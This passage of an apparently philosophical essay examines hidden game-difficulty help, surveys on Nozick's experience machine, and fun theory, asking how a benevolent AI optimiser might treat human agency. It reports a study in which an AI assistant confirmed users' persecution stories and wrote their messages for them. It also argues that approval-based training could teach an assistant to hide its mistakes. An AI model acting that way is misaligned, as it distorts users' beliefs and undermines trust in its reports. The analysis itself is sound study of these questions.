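*Dynamic difficulty adjustment* means changing how hard a game is while someone plays it. The software repeatedly estimates how well the player is doing, predicts whether she is about to get bored, get frustrated or quit, and changes the difficulty.

Hunicke and Chapman built an early system called Hamlet into the shooting game *Half-Life* and described it in *AI for Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Games* (2004). Hamlet looks for "flailing", when a player keeps running out of what she needs to get through a fight. It treats the damage she takes at each moment as a random quantity with average μ and standard deviation σ. After *t* moments, the total damage is roughly normally distributed, with average *t*μ and standard deviation σ√*t*. The chance that she runs out of health is the chance that this total exceeds her remaining health.

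Suppose the player has 45 points of health and loses 4 points a second on average, with a standard deviation of 5. Over the next ten seconds, she can expect to lose 40 points, give or take about 16, so she has about a 38 per cent chance of dying. If Hamlet leaves a health pack worth 25 points where she will find it at once, the chance drops to about 3 per cent. Hamlet could also make the enemies already attacking her less accurate, or weaken those she hasn't met yet.

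Hunicke and Chapman planned two policies for using these powers. The "comfort zone" would keep a player's health at around half, with occasional dips to a quarter. They compare it to a benevolent babysitter who steps in often but leaves room for mistakes. The "discomfort zone", for experienced players, would have them fighting back from 15 or 20 per cent health most of the time. When they wrote the paper, they hadn't yet tested Hamlet on players. They intended to fit players with heart-rate monitors and count the system a success if players survived longer and were just as aroused.

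Both policies are forms of top-up help, with a target for health instead of money. If the adjustment worked perfectly, a player who improved would meet tougher enemies and be in about as much danger as before. Her skill would still decide which enemies she could beat. It would also decide particular fights, because Hamlet responds to repeated trouble and doesn't rescue her from every mistake. So the designers keep the average result fairly steady and let single results vary. An optimiser could do the same with the restaurant owner's evenings, but she would have control over each evening and very little over how her year went.

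Hamlet had no precise measure of how much help was best. *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (2017) describes a system with such a measure, built for games made by Electronic Arts, a large publisher. The system represents a player's progress through the levels as a network of states, with a probability for each move between them. Changing the difficulty changes those probabilities, and the system chooses the difficulties that keep the player in the network longest. In several of the company's games, it raised engagement by up to 9 per cent, with a neutral effect on revenue. A 9 per cent gain is about five extra minutes for someone who would have played for an hour.

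This is a modest effect, and it isn't an effect on enjoyment. A system can keep someone playing for longer without making the game more enjoyable. Suppose a player has reached the last level of a game and has a 10 per cent chance of giving up after each loss. If she has a 50 per cent chance of winning each attempt, she will make 1.8 attempts on average before she wins or gives up. If the system cuts her chance of winning to 10 per cent, she will make 5.3. A system that maximised only the time she spent would therefore make her lose, unless losing made her much more likely to give up. On earlier levels, winning leads to more of the game, so the same system would have a reason to help her win.

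Patent Arcade's *U.S. Patent no. 10,286,323* summarises a related Electronic Arts patent, issued in 2019. The patent reasonably assumes that people who enjoy a game less will play it less. But playing more doesn't necessarily mean enjoying the game more, because people also keep playing out of habit, or because they can't bear to stop one level short. In the patented method, the game compares a player's results with the expected results and uses the comparison to pick a "seed", the starting number from which a program generates its apparently random events. The player would see an ordinary shuffle, although the system had chosen it based on her results. The patent doesn't show that any game works this way, but it does show how easily a designer could help players through events that seem random.

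### Why designers hide the help

Hunicke and Chapman wanted Hamlet's changes to be as seamless as possible. If an enemy suddenly starts missing, the player stops believing in the game world. They therefore saw an advantage in making changes offstage, although these take longer to have an effect and are harder to get right.

Designers also worry about players' pride. *Player experience and deceptive expectations of difficulty adaptation in digital games* (Denisova and Cairns, 2019) notes that adjusting the difficulty to a player's progress can take away her sense of achievement. In multiplayer games such as *Mario Kart*, experienced players may resent the help that others get. *Adaptation in Digital Games*, an earlier paper by Denisova and Cairns, raised the possibility that players who get such adjustments have a watered-down experience instead of a true challenge.

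If these worries are right, telling players about the adjustment should spoil the game. Denisova and Cairns tested this with 120 people and a 90-second game about shooting zombie toys. For half of them, the clock imperceptibly ran slower or faster depending on how well they played. The rest had an ordinary clock. Within each half, a third were told nothing about an adaptive clock, a third were told that the clock adapted, and a third were also told how it worked. Some players therefore had an adaptive clock without knowing it, while some with an ordinary clock thought it was adapting.

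The adaptive clock made people feel more immersed. A full description of it did too, and worked about equally well whether or not it was true. People given a brief description scored 408 points and those given the full one scored 384, compared with 336 for those told nothing. A second study, with 60 people and a longer game, again found that telling players about an adaptation increased immersion.

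This is mildly encouraging for an honest optimiser. Yudkowsky feared that people who rely on help will stop using their own strength, but these players seem to have tried harder, and some deliberately played to gain extra time. However, the game was short and meant nothing to them, and they knew about the help before they started. No player found out afterwards that a victory she was proud of had been arranged, so this doesn't test whether hidden help spoils achievement.

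The second study also shows how being open about help can change what people do. In its game, a girl collects sweets while monsters chase her. A player who collected most of the sweets got a harder next level, and one who collected the bare minimum got an easier one. Anyone who knew this and wanted an easier level could collect fewer sweets. Top-up help always creates this temptation, so a designer who relies on it has another reason to keep it secret. Flat help doesn't reward anyone for doing badly, so a designer can announce it without trouble.

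A designer can also let players set the difficulty themselves. In *How to Present Game Difficulty Choices?* (Smeddinck, Mandryk and colleagues, 2016), 40 people played a game in which they flapped a bird's wings to fly as high as possible. Each person played three versions and rated them on five-point scales. One version set the difficulty through a menu, one through a choice built into the game (a bigger jetpack boost at the start meant a harder flight), and one automatically.

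| How the difficulty was set | Felt autonomy | Interest and enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| Choice built into the game | 3.07 | 3.34 |
| Menu | 2.90 | 3.38 |
| Automatically | 2.68 | 3.30 |

Automatic adjustment made people feel less autonomous than the built-in choice did, but they enjoyed the game about as much. A second study, in which 18 people played a version of the game *fl0w*, had a similar result, and this time the difference in autonomy between the menu and automatic adjustment was reliable. In interviews after the first study, three-quarters of the players said they liked being able to change settings. Nine liked the idea of automatic adjustment and six didn't.

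People can notice that they have less control, and say they would prefer more, without enjoying themselves any less. These players played one-minute rounds of a game about a bird, and a lifetime of automatic adjustment might feel very different. But if the result held more widely, a hedonist optimiser would have little reason to give people control, while a desire theorist would have a good reason to. Doing so would also sacrifice little enjoyment, since having control did not measurably reduce these players' enjoyment.

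### Odds that feel fair

Some game designers alter the odds because players object to true randomness. In a 2010 talk, Sid Meier, who designed the *Civilization* strategy games, described players who felt cheated when they lost battles they were likely to win. Several *Fire Emblem* games display a percentage chance that an attack will hit but use a different one. They draw two random numbers from 0 to 99, and the attack hits if their average is below the displayed figure. Because averages cluster around the middle, likely attacks hit more often than the displayed chance, and unlikely ones hit less often.

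| Displayed chance of a hit | Actual chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1% |
| 25% | 12.75% |
| 50% | 50.5% |
| 75% | 87.75% |
| 90% | 98.1% |

This probably feels fair because many people treat a 90 per cent chance as a guarantee. If the real odds matched the displayed ones, they would miss one such shot in ten and remember every miss. In Rutledge's equation, their expectations are too high, so accurate odds would give them more bad surprises than good ones. The altered odds make the results match what people expect, but they also make the displayed number wrong.

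The false number does some harm. A player who sees 25 per cent and decides to attack has half the chance she thinks. She will plan badly, as people would if an optimiser lied about when it would rescue them. And because the game confirms her feeling that 90 per cent means "nearly always", she never learns how often a 90 per cent chance fails.

A designer could avoid the lie by giving the player an 88 per cent chance and displaying 88. This is more generous than an honest 75, but it may not feel fair for long, since people who expect to hit at 90 will presumably expect to hit at 88 too. It may be better to keep the average hit rate equal to the displayed chance and make the luck more even. For a 90 per cent shot, the game could shuffle ten cards, nine marked "hit" and one marked "miss", and deal all ten before reshuffling. Each set of ten would contain exactly nine hits, and two misses in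 a row would be ten times rarer than with independent draws. The game would have to explain the cards, because the chance of a hit changes as they run out. Players who kept count would then know when a shot was safe, giving them more control and fewer grievances.

So a world with honest odds could probably feel fair, but luck might have to be less extreme than in ours, or people might have to be better at judging odds. These game designers altered the odds but didn't make every attack hit, which would have been dull. This supports the view that people enjoy some uncertainty, though it doesn't show that they need it to have agency.

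### Games between unequal minds

In all these cases, a human designer sets up the game in advance for other humans. Isaksen, Togelius and colleagues (2016), in *Playing Games Across the Superintelligence Divide*, ask what games a superintelligence might choose to play with people. Since nobody has met one, they reason from games in which people are the cleverer side. They sort these by who is playing and by what the game is for:

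| | Adult and child | Expert and novice | Human and animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | Hide and seek | Handicaps in Go or golf | Hamster wheels |
| Learning | Tee-ball | Coaching | Dog tricks |
| Observational | Watching a playground | Watching professional sport | Birdwatching |
| Domination | Forced play | Killing weaker players for fun | Bullfighting |

Friendly games are for the enjoyment of everyone involved, and usually everyone has chosen to play. In learning games, the stronger side teaches a skill or a way of behaving. In observational games, one side only watches. In domination games, the weaker side doesn't enjoy the game and may have no choice. "Domination" here is narrower than in Pettit's sense, which would cover even friendly games if a superintelligence could change them whenever it liked.

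The friendly games help weaker players in different ways. A weaker Go player starts with extra stones on the board, which is flat help because she gets the same number however she plays, and each good move still improves her position. An adult who secretly plays badly enough for a child to win is giving top-up help, and the child's moves hardly matter. Golf is in between, because a handicap is fixed for the round but depends on earlier results.

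Isaksen and colleagues imagine a superintelligence staging car chases for people who still like to drive, and taking the wheel if anything dangerous is about to happen. It might also send city-devouring monsters for everyone to defeat together. They compare the feeling to the mixture of terror and comfort a small child feels when a parent pretends to be a monster. If this works for adults, people could have much of the excitement of danger without the danger, though perhaps only while they didn't think too hard about the superintelligence being in control.

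The comparison with children is more favourable than the one with animals, mainly because children grow up. A parent who teaches a child to play fair and plan ahead is making herself less necessary, whereas a hamster wheel keeps the hamster busy but just as dependent on its owner. Isaksen and colleagues suggest that being a pet is a useful model of how a superintelligence might treat people, protecting them and meeting their needs while limiting what they do. An optimiser could provide games that help people become more independent or games that only keep them busy. People might enjoy both equally, so their enjoyment wouldn't show which kind they were playing.

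Isaksen and colleagues also suggest that a superintelligence that understood people deeply might design games to make them healthier and happier, and that people might welcome these games. But someone who keeps playing games meant to change her could lose track of which values are her own and which her companion wants her to have. It can also be hard to know when to stop, as with tickling, which can quickly turn from fun to distress. These are arguments by analogy, and they don't claim to know what a superintelligence would want. Researchers can already look for this confusion about values, though, in conversations with AI systems.

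### What people approve of

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied how people use Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. The paper counts a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Losing a skill isn't enough by itself, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is no more disempowered on this definition.

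Being free of situational disempowerment isn't the same as having agency. A restaurant owner who knows that an optimiser tops up her takings, and keeps cooking because she values it, isn't situationally disempowered, even though her work makes no difference to what she earns. The study is about whether an assistant distorts people's choices, and it offers little evidence on whether those choices affect what happens.

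A conversation rarely reveals what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They rated conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of three scales:

- **Reality distortion:** failing to correct a wrong statistic is mild, and confirming a delusion about a government plot is severe.
- **Value judgement distortion:** a user who sometimes asks for the assistant's opinion is at the mild end, and one who trusts only its ethical guidance is at the severe end.
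- **Action distortion:** asking "should I send this now?" is mild, and handing over many decisions in different parts of life is severe.

The sample was 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A language model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger model rated the rest. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, which is a loose standard. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

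Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300, though at a hundred million conversations a day that would be 76,000. Counting every kind, moderate or severe potential for the assistant to take over people's judgement was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 per cent. It appeared in under 1 per cent of conversations about software, which made up around 40 per cent of use.

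Some users asked the assistant to write their romantic messages word for word, and it did, along with emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before replying. Others built up stories of persecution, which the assistant confirmed. In most of these patterns, users asked for what they got. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. They found actual reality distortion, such as someone acting on a false belief, in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and actual action distortion, such as someone regretting a message, in 0.018 per cent. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret something don't always come back to say so.

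The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. On each of the three scales, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs up than average. Approval was also above average where users had actually adopted false beliefs, but it was well below average where they had acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own.

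Whether people complained seems to depend on whether they noticed what had happened. Most of those who came to believe something false kept believing it, so they saw nothing to complain about. Those who sent a scripted message and regretted it said things like "it wasn't me". This looks like evidence that people care whether their actions are their own, but the messages often led to rejection or an argument. We don't know how people felt when a scripted message worked. If they were delighted, the regret was about the result rather than about using someone else's words.

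The ratings have other weaknesses. People chose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer to the same question. Some raters may also have had good reason to approve of the answers they got. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may have a robust desire to defer, and someone can sensibly ask for help with a painful letter without losing control of her life.

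Even so, the pattern is a serious problem for an optimiser that learns what is good for people from what they approve of. Suppose the restaurant owner suspects her cook of disloyalty and asks an assistant about it. One reply says he is clearly betraying her, and another asks what she has seen. If she tends to approve of the first reply, an assistant trained on her approval will learn to give it. She will lower her rating later only if she sacks the cook and finds out he was innocent. Training can prevent that lower rating by making the assistant more truthful or by making its mistakes harder to discover, and her ratings are the same in both cases. A superintelligence would be much better than any present assistant at making its mistakes hard to discover.

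Developers don't usually train on raw approval alone. Many use a *preference model*, a program that learns to predict which replies people prefer and then scores the assistant's replies during training. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each, and picked the replies the model scored highest. This didn't change the rate of disempowering answers much, which is a better result than users' thumbs ratings would suggest, but it means the model didn't protect people from those answers.

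Sharma and colleagues propose training on people's long-term outcomes and having assistants check in with users periodically. Waiting would identify the messages that users later regret. It would help less with someone who still believes the false story a year later, because her considered opinion would be as mistaken as her first one. An optimiser would first have to make sure she could find out what it had done before it could safely learn from her approval.

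## Surveys of what people say they want

Users rate an assistant after it has helped them, when it may already have changed their beliefs. A survey can instead ask people in advance which life they would choose. Philosophers have mostly done this with Nozick's experience machine, while psychologists have asked people directly how much happiness and freedom they would like.

### Nozick's three machines

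Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines neuropsychologists who can stimulate a woman's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend while she floats in a tank. She picks two years of experiences from a large library, then comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to pick the next two years. While she is in the tank, she thinks it is really happening. Nobody outside needs her, because everyone else can plug in too.

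In Robert Nozick's 1989 version of the experience machine, a person decides whether to plug in for the rest of her life, and friendly beings from another galaxy supply the machines. An optional random device makes her experiences uncertain. The machine can therefore provide chance as well as enjoyment, so anyone who still refuses it must want something else.

Nozick says people wish to do things, to be a certain way, and to have contact with a reality that people didn't make. He then imagines machines that supply some of what the experience machine lacks. A *transformation machine* would turn someone into whatever sort of person she would like to be, provided she was still herself. A *result machine* would produce in the world any result she would have produced.

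The result machine comes closest to a benevolent optimiser. If the restaurant owner used one, real guests would eat real soup and enjoy it, but she wouldn't have made the soup. Nozick finds "their living of our lives for us" the most disturbing thing about all these machines.

The result machine makes the soup she would have made, whereas an optimiser would presumably make a better one. If she were a worse cook, the machine's soup would be worse. The outcome therefore depends on what she would have done, as it does under flat help, but she spends the evening doing nothing. Anyone who thinks she is missing out must believe that agency requires her to actually make choices and act on them.

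The experience machine differs from ordinary life in two ways:

| | Real events | Simulated events |
|---|---|---|
| She acts for herself | Ordinary life | A video game |
| A machine acts for her | The result machine | The experience machine |

Someone who prefers ordinary life to the experience machine may care about reality, agency or both. To measure how much people value agency alone, a survey would have to compare two lives that are equally real but differ in agency. The well-known surveys compare ordinary life with the experience machine, so they can't separate the two. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, points to the meaning and fulfilment that people find in virtual environments such as Second Life, where users decide what to do and meet other real people. The simulated surroundings apparently don't put these users off, but they chose to be there.

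### Who would plug in

Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, asked 79 people whether they would plug into the machine as Nozick described it in 1974, and only 16 per cent said they would. This is awkward for hedonists, because the machine offers the more enjoyable life. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused disregarded part of the scenario, for example by worrying that the machine would go wrong. And 9 per cent said something like "getting out every two years would be depressing", which is not a reason to prefer reality.

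Critics of the thought experiment also attribute people's refusal to enter the machine to *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for things as they are. If this bias keeps people out of the machine, it should also keep them in once they are there. In 2010, De Brigard tested this by asking students to imagine that they had been in a machine all along because somebody had connected the wrong person. As quoted in *A response to experience machine* (2022), the scenario let them either stay connected and forget the conversation or go back to their real lives.

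De Brigard put the question to 72 undergraduates, 24 for each of three versions. The Chronicle of Higher Education gives the results:

| What the students learned about their real life | Chose to go back to it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They were in a maximum security prison | 13% |
| They were multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50% |

About half the students would rather stay in the machine than be rich in Monaco, which is hard to explain if people care a lot about reality for its own sake. The groups were small, though, and the difference between 54 and 50 per cent is one student. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites only the 13 per cent from the prison scenario. This makes the reversal look more dramatic than it was, because most people would avoid prison whatever they thought of reality.

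Reversing the story also reverses the bias, because the machine is now the status quo. Weijers tried to remove the bias by inventing a stranger, Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences took place in the machine. Boris must settle permanently in one or the other, and respondents say which would be best for him. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) reports that 54.5 per cent of 82 people chose the machine.

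Opposition to the machine therefore falls from 84 per cent to about 45 per cent. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, attributes 16 points of the fall to removing irrelevant details from the story, 12 to asking about a stranger and 12 to evening out the status quo. On this breakdown, status quo bias explains less than a third of the fall.

The effect of asking about a stranger matters here because an optimiser always chooses for someone else. *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, by Löhr, also notes that some people who refuse the machine for themselves would advise a stranger to enter it permanently. These people may be thinking of comfort when they advise a stranger and of their own plans when they choose for themselves, though researchers tend to treat the advice to the stranger as the more rational answer. An optimiser that reasoned about everyone as these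 respondents reasoned about Boris would give people more enjoyment and less control than they would choose for themselves.

The machine in the Boris story offers more than easy pleasure. People in the story who have tried it remember an unpredictable experience in which they seemed to make their own decisions, strive for goals and sometimes grieve. About 45 per cent of respondents still chose reality. Unless they misread the question, they wanted something that no feeling could supply, rather than more uncertainty or a stronger feeling of being in charge.

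Rowland objects that the survey makes the machine much more enjoyable than reality, so even people who value reality might choose the machine. He gave 81 people a version in which Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 chose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises this version for not letting people answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 wrote in their explanation that it made no difference.

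The larger problem is that these people didn't have to give up any pleasure to choose reality. Someone who was almost certain that only pleasure matters should still choose reality when the pleasure is equal, in case she is wrong. The survey shows that people give reality some weight, but that weight could be very small, just as a single dollar would decide a choice between two otherwise equal jobs.

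### Friends and pills

Preferring one's present life isn't always a bias. A student who left De Brigard's machine might lose all her friends. Weijers wondered whether such losses accounted for most of the supposed bias. He asked 140 American online workers whether they should accept a permanent place in a machine that would give them enhanced versions of their favourite people, but no contact with anyone real. Even so, 42 per cent said they should. When he told another 101 people that their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and would be out of reach for good, 68 per cent said they should plug in.

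Much of what people value in reality seems to be the company of others. If so, their refusal of the experience machine is weak evidence of how they would feel about an optimiser, which could improve the world and leave everyone's friends in it. About a third of the second group would stay out even when everyone they love has gone in, which is better evidence that people also value something else about reality.

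The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a 2018 study in which Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that makes life feel much better but doesn't change what a person perceives. In their survey, 29 per cent accepted the machine and 53 per cent accepted the pill.

This pill is much like what an optimiser would offer if it raised people's average mood and left the rest of their lives alone. Nearly half the respondents turned it down, although it would have left them in the real world and free to run their own lives. Perhaps they wanted their feelings to fit their circumstances. If a cook feels wonderful after ruining a wedding dinner, her feelings don't fit what happened, even if she knows the dinner is ruined. Some respondents may just have disliked the idea of a drug.

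### How much happiness people would choose

De Brigard, Weijers and Rowland surveyed students and online workers, mostly in English-speaking countries, and asked them to choose between two whole lives. Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018) asked far more people a simpler question in *How Much Is Enough in a Perfect World?*. They asked 2,392 people in one study and 6,239 in another how much happiness, pleasure, freedom, health, self-esteem and intelligence they would choose if they could have their ideal, and how long they would choose to live.

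The typical participant wanted about 70 to 80 per cent of the maximum, according to Briefly's *How Much Happiness Is Enough in a Perfect World?*, which summarises the larger study and says that the participants came from 27 countries. Philosophers and economists, by contrast, often assume that people would take as much of any good thing as they could get if nothing stood in the way.

People in what the researchers call holistic cultures, which emphasise contradiction, change and context, chose lower levels of all seven goods than people elsewhere. This finding has been connected with East Asian traditions. Medical Xpress (2018) reports that the pattern across countries makes collectivism, the habit of putting the group before the individual, an unlikely alternative explanation.

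Some people avoid the ends of any scale, whatever the question. This habit could explain part of why people everywhere stopped short of the maximum, but it probably doesn't explain the cultural difference. When Hornsey and colleagues asked about ideals for society, people from holistic cultures gave answers no lower than anyone else's. The habit should have lowered those answers too.

These answers don't clearly support the limit claim. People offered unlimited happiness asked for about three-quarters of it, but they also asked for about three-quarters of the available freedom. If they had been giving up happiness to keep control of their lives, they should have wanted freedom at or near its maximum. They seem instead to think that a good life contains a moderate amount of most things. Hornsey describes notions of perfection that "embrace both light and dark".

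It is also unclear what respondents took the top of the scale to mean. Someone who thinks total happiness means smiling all the time may choose 75 for that reason, but she might choose 95 if she knew that a person could be that happy and still feel sad at a funeral. And 75 per cent of the most happiness anyone can imagine may be much more than most people have now.

Nozick gives another reason for choosing less than the maximum. He thinks most people would prefer a life that gets happier to one that gets less happy, even if the improving life contained slightly less happiness in total. For example, many people would choose, for themselves or their children, a life that scores 4, 6, 8 and 9 in its four quarters over one that scores 9, 8, 7 and 4, although the first totals 27 and the second 28. An optimiser that gave everyone a 10 from birth would make an improving life impossible.

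### Chosen limits and imposed limits

Suppose the restaurant owner asks for a 7.5 and the optimiser gives her that, though it could have supplied a 10. The limit claim is then true of her, but because of what she wants. If her neighbour asked for a 10, respecting his choice would mean giving him a 10.

The argument from agency is meant to set a limit that applies even to someone who would rather have a guarantee. Hornsey and colleagues' results don't support such a limit. An optimiser that set everyone's enjoyment at 75 per cent because this was the usual answer would override the people who wanted more, and the differences between cultures suggest that no single figure would suit everyone.

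The two kinds of limit also have different downsides. A person who chooses 75 and gets it has lost nothing on a desire theory of wellbeing, but on a hedonist theory she has made a mistake, and the optimiser has to decide whether to let her make it. A limit the optimiser imposes for the sake of agency might leave her with less than she wants, whichever theory is true.

None of these surveys asked people which decisions they would hand over to a capable AI and which they would keep. The result machine would suit such a question well, because it leaves people in the real world with their friends. A researcher could offer the restaurant owner a machine that ran the kitchen exactly as well as she did, then one that ran it better, and ask how much better it would have to be before she let it take over. Her answer would show how much she values running the kitchen herself. Asking the same about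 choosing a partner, bringing up children and voting would show which decisions she would keep however much better the machine was at making them.

### Choosing a life one cannot picture

Imagining these lives is difficult even for experts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, among people who preferred reality, Löhr found failures of imagination, such as ignoring the terms of the story, in 46 per cent of philosophers and 39 per cent of laypeople. Weijers told his respondents that they had already tried the machine and remembered it as wonderful, but reading this isn't much like having had the experience.

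A stated preference is still good evidence of what someone wants now. If she says she would refuse, an optimiser that respects her has a reason not to go ahead without her consent, even if she has misunderstood the offer. It can explain the offer better and ask again. Her answer is much weaker evidence of what she would enjoy, or of what she would want once she had lived the life it offers.

People could try a new life before deciding whether to keep it. Nozick's 1974 experience machine allows this, since users come out every two years and choose again. But De Brigard's survey of students suggests that many people prefer to carry on with whatever life they believe they have been living, so a trial would make them reluctant to leave the new one. An optimiser that wanted agreement could start managing people's lives before asking permission, and many who would have refused beforehand would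 then agree. It would be safer to ask both before and after, and to rely only on answers that match. If they differ, the optimiser should probably follow the earlier answer, which it had less chance to influence.

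## What follows for accounts of a good future

The surveys asked people to judge a future life described in a few sentences. Yudkowsky, several philosophers and at least two novelists have described such lives in much more detail, and they disagree about how much people living them should have to do for themselves.

### What fun theory asks for

Yudkowsky would rather replace bad work with good work than get rid of work. He mocks the common prophecy that machines will do all the work and people will play computer games. He argues that good games take effort, so by the same reasoning people will want programs that get them past the hard parts, and finally everyone will sit in front of a screen showing that they have won.

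He still makes an exception for goals such as curing cancer, because one patient's suffering outweighs all the fun of looking for the cure. But such goals come to an end, and a very long life also needs activities that people value while they are doing them. His example is a race in which a runner must compete against real runners, use her own skill and willpower, and have a real chance of winning or losing.

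Yudkowsky means by this that no outside optimiser has picked the winner. He adds that he isn't talking about physical determinism, so this differs from the chance claim, though it sounds similar. A race meets his condition even if a champion is certain to beat a field of beginners, but not if an optimiser arranged a photo finish. The result therefore has to depend on the runners, and it is uncertain only when they are evenly matched. Some of his readers wanted more. One said he really enjoys a game only if he fails at it repeatedly until he gets good. An optimiser that let this man fail would be giving him what he enjoys, so even his taste doesn't support the limit claim.

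Living by one's own strength requires more than having outcomes depend on one's choices. If a button granted whatever the restaurant owner asked for, the outcome would depend entirely on her choices, but she would do none of the work herself. *31 Laws of Fun* criticises imagined utopias for offering more and more buttons whose effects are less and less comprehensible. It recommends asking what people could do with their own brains and bodies, or with tools they understand how to build, and says that living in a utopia should make them stronger over time.

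Few people live like this now. In *[SEQ RERUN] Living By Your Own Strength*, a thread for rereading Yudkowsky's essay, one reader asked who would want to make her own tools when she could buy them from an expert and concentrate on her life. A comment in another copy of the thread pointed out that our ancestors already divided their labour among men, women, children and slaves. These objections seem right about tools. The restaurant owner didn't forge her knives, and she doesn't think the dinner is any less hers, though she might if somebody else had cooked it. The demand is more reasonable if each person decides which things to do by her own strength, and an optimiser could then supply the rest.

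### Tempting options and pleasant surprises

Even if she decides to cook, the button is still there. In *Harmful Options* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a computer game with a long, difficult route to each goal and an always-visible side corridor that leads straight there, with all the same rewards along the way. A player who never takes the corridor may still enjoy the game less, because she knows with every alien she shoots that she didn't need to.

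An extra option can't make an ideally rational agent worse off if she knows it is worse, since she can ignore it. Yudkowsky gives several reasons why people aren't like that. Comparing options takes effort. People also feel a loss 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain, so a diner who picks one dessert from fourteen may mind missing the other thirteen. People can't be counting every rejected dish as a full loss, though, or even choosing between two equally good desserts would be unpleasant. The general evidence that more choice makes people less satisfied is weak. A reader pointed to research, publicised by the economist Tyler Cowen in 2009, that found no significant effect.

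Video games provide more direct evidence about the corridor. One reader plays the role-playing game *Skyrim* on a hard setting and finds it more satisfying overall, but he can lower the difficulty at any time and is tempted to do so after every difficult battle. Another reported that players of *Deus Ex: Human Revolution* can get round almost every obstacle through the ventilation system, and that this is frustrating even though nobody has to use it.

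If the corridor would spoil the game, closing it takes away some of the player's easy enjoyment tonight but gives her more over the year, so it isn't much of a limit. She could also ask the optimiser to close it, but asking doesn't help people who can't tell which options will harm them. Yudkowsky asks whether it is benevolent to offer someone a choice that she is certain to get wrong. He thinks adults are very rarely justified in removing the choices of other adults who haven't chosen to trust them, but he leaves open what a superintelligence may do. If a superintelligence removed every option that a person would wrongly take, it would be arranging her life much as Molina's God could.

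Uncertainty matters more directly in Yudkowsky's advice about hope. He once played a game that showed him at the start every ability his character could acquire. He thought this was a mistake, because it gave him all the good news at once and left him comparing his weak character with what it might become. He then compares a world where everybody knows what new abilities they will gain as they age with one where older people refuse to talk about some of them. The second world feels more alive to him, because he would have to stay alive to find out what happens next.

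Several game designers disagreed in the comments, saying that players will regret permanent choices made without knowing where they lead. One compared this to attending a college that hides its graduation requirements. Yudkowsky answered that the fault lay in the permanent choices, and that a better game would offer more than one way of doing things. Both sides could be right, because hiding information makes a person worse at steering only when a decision depends on it. One reader suggested an unexpected bonus that suits the character however the player has developed it. This is close to flat help, because players get about the same benefit whatever they chose earlier.

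Hope is the only part of fun theory that clearly needs uncertainty. The person has to be uncertain, but the optimiser can know exactly what is coming. If people aren't misled about what to expect, good and bad surprises cancel out on average, so the benefit must also come from looking forward to them. Some people wouldn't get that benefit. One reader loves spoilers, plans his holidays in detail, and would rather read a film's plot on Wikipedia than see the film.

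### The Culture and its Minds

Iain M. Banks's science-fiction novels describe the Culture, a civilisation about eleven thousand years old that has no money and no poverty. Its people have glands that release euphoric drugs on command, and they usually live for about four hundred healthy years before choosing to die. Superintelligent machines called Minds run the main ships and population centres. *Amputation of Destiny*, another essay in Yudkowsky's series, quotes a passage from *Consider Phlebas* about the one desire the Culture can't satisfy from within, the urge not to feel useless. The Culture therefore interferes in less advanced societies to do good.

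Yudkowsky thinks the main problem with the Culture is that it has Minds at all, however kindly they behave. He compares them with Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia, who defeats the White Witch while the four children contribute little. People in the Culture can help with its good works, but a Mind would do them better and faster, and inventing small roles for people won't make them feel needed. He proposes either keeping superintelligences off the "local playing field" or creating people with different emotions, who wouldn't feel overshadowed.

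Dependence alone would not resolve this complaint. Every detail of the restaurant could depend on its owner, and she could still feel unimportant because the Mind next door cooks better. If she wants people to need her cooking, the optimiser has to leave some of them without a better dinner. That supports the limit claim, because the guests lose some enjoyment so that she can matter. But Yudkowsky's example about cancer shows that he wouldn't prolong anyone's suffering to make a rescuer feel useful, so the losses would have to be about as minor as a disappointing dinner.

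One reader objected that people need the Minds to protect them from would-be conquerors. Yudkowsky suggested that people should grow into Minds themselves, at a pace that suits them. Another reader replied that at least one person out of six billion will want to do it immediately and will then overshadow everybody else. To prevent this, the optimiser would have to limit that person's agency for the sake of everybody else's. It is also unclear how many people object to being overshadowed. Most amateur violinists know that they will never be the best and that recordings are better, but they still play in quartets.

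### Editing minds instead of arranging worlds

Boredom is a fact about human brains, so a critic might say it would be simpler to edit it out than to arrange a universe of suitable challenges around it. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, a character called Peer does roughly this by giving himself one passion after another, such as collecting butterflies or making table legs on a lathe. Someone who values experience for itself could be as happy at Peer's lathe as in any real contest, and would not need fun theory.

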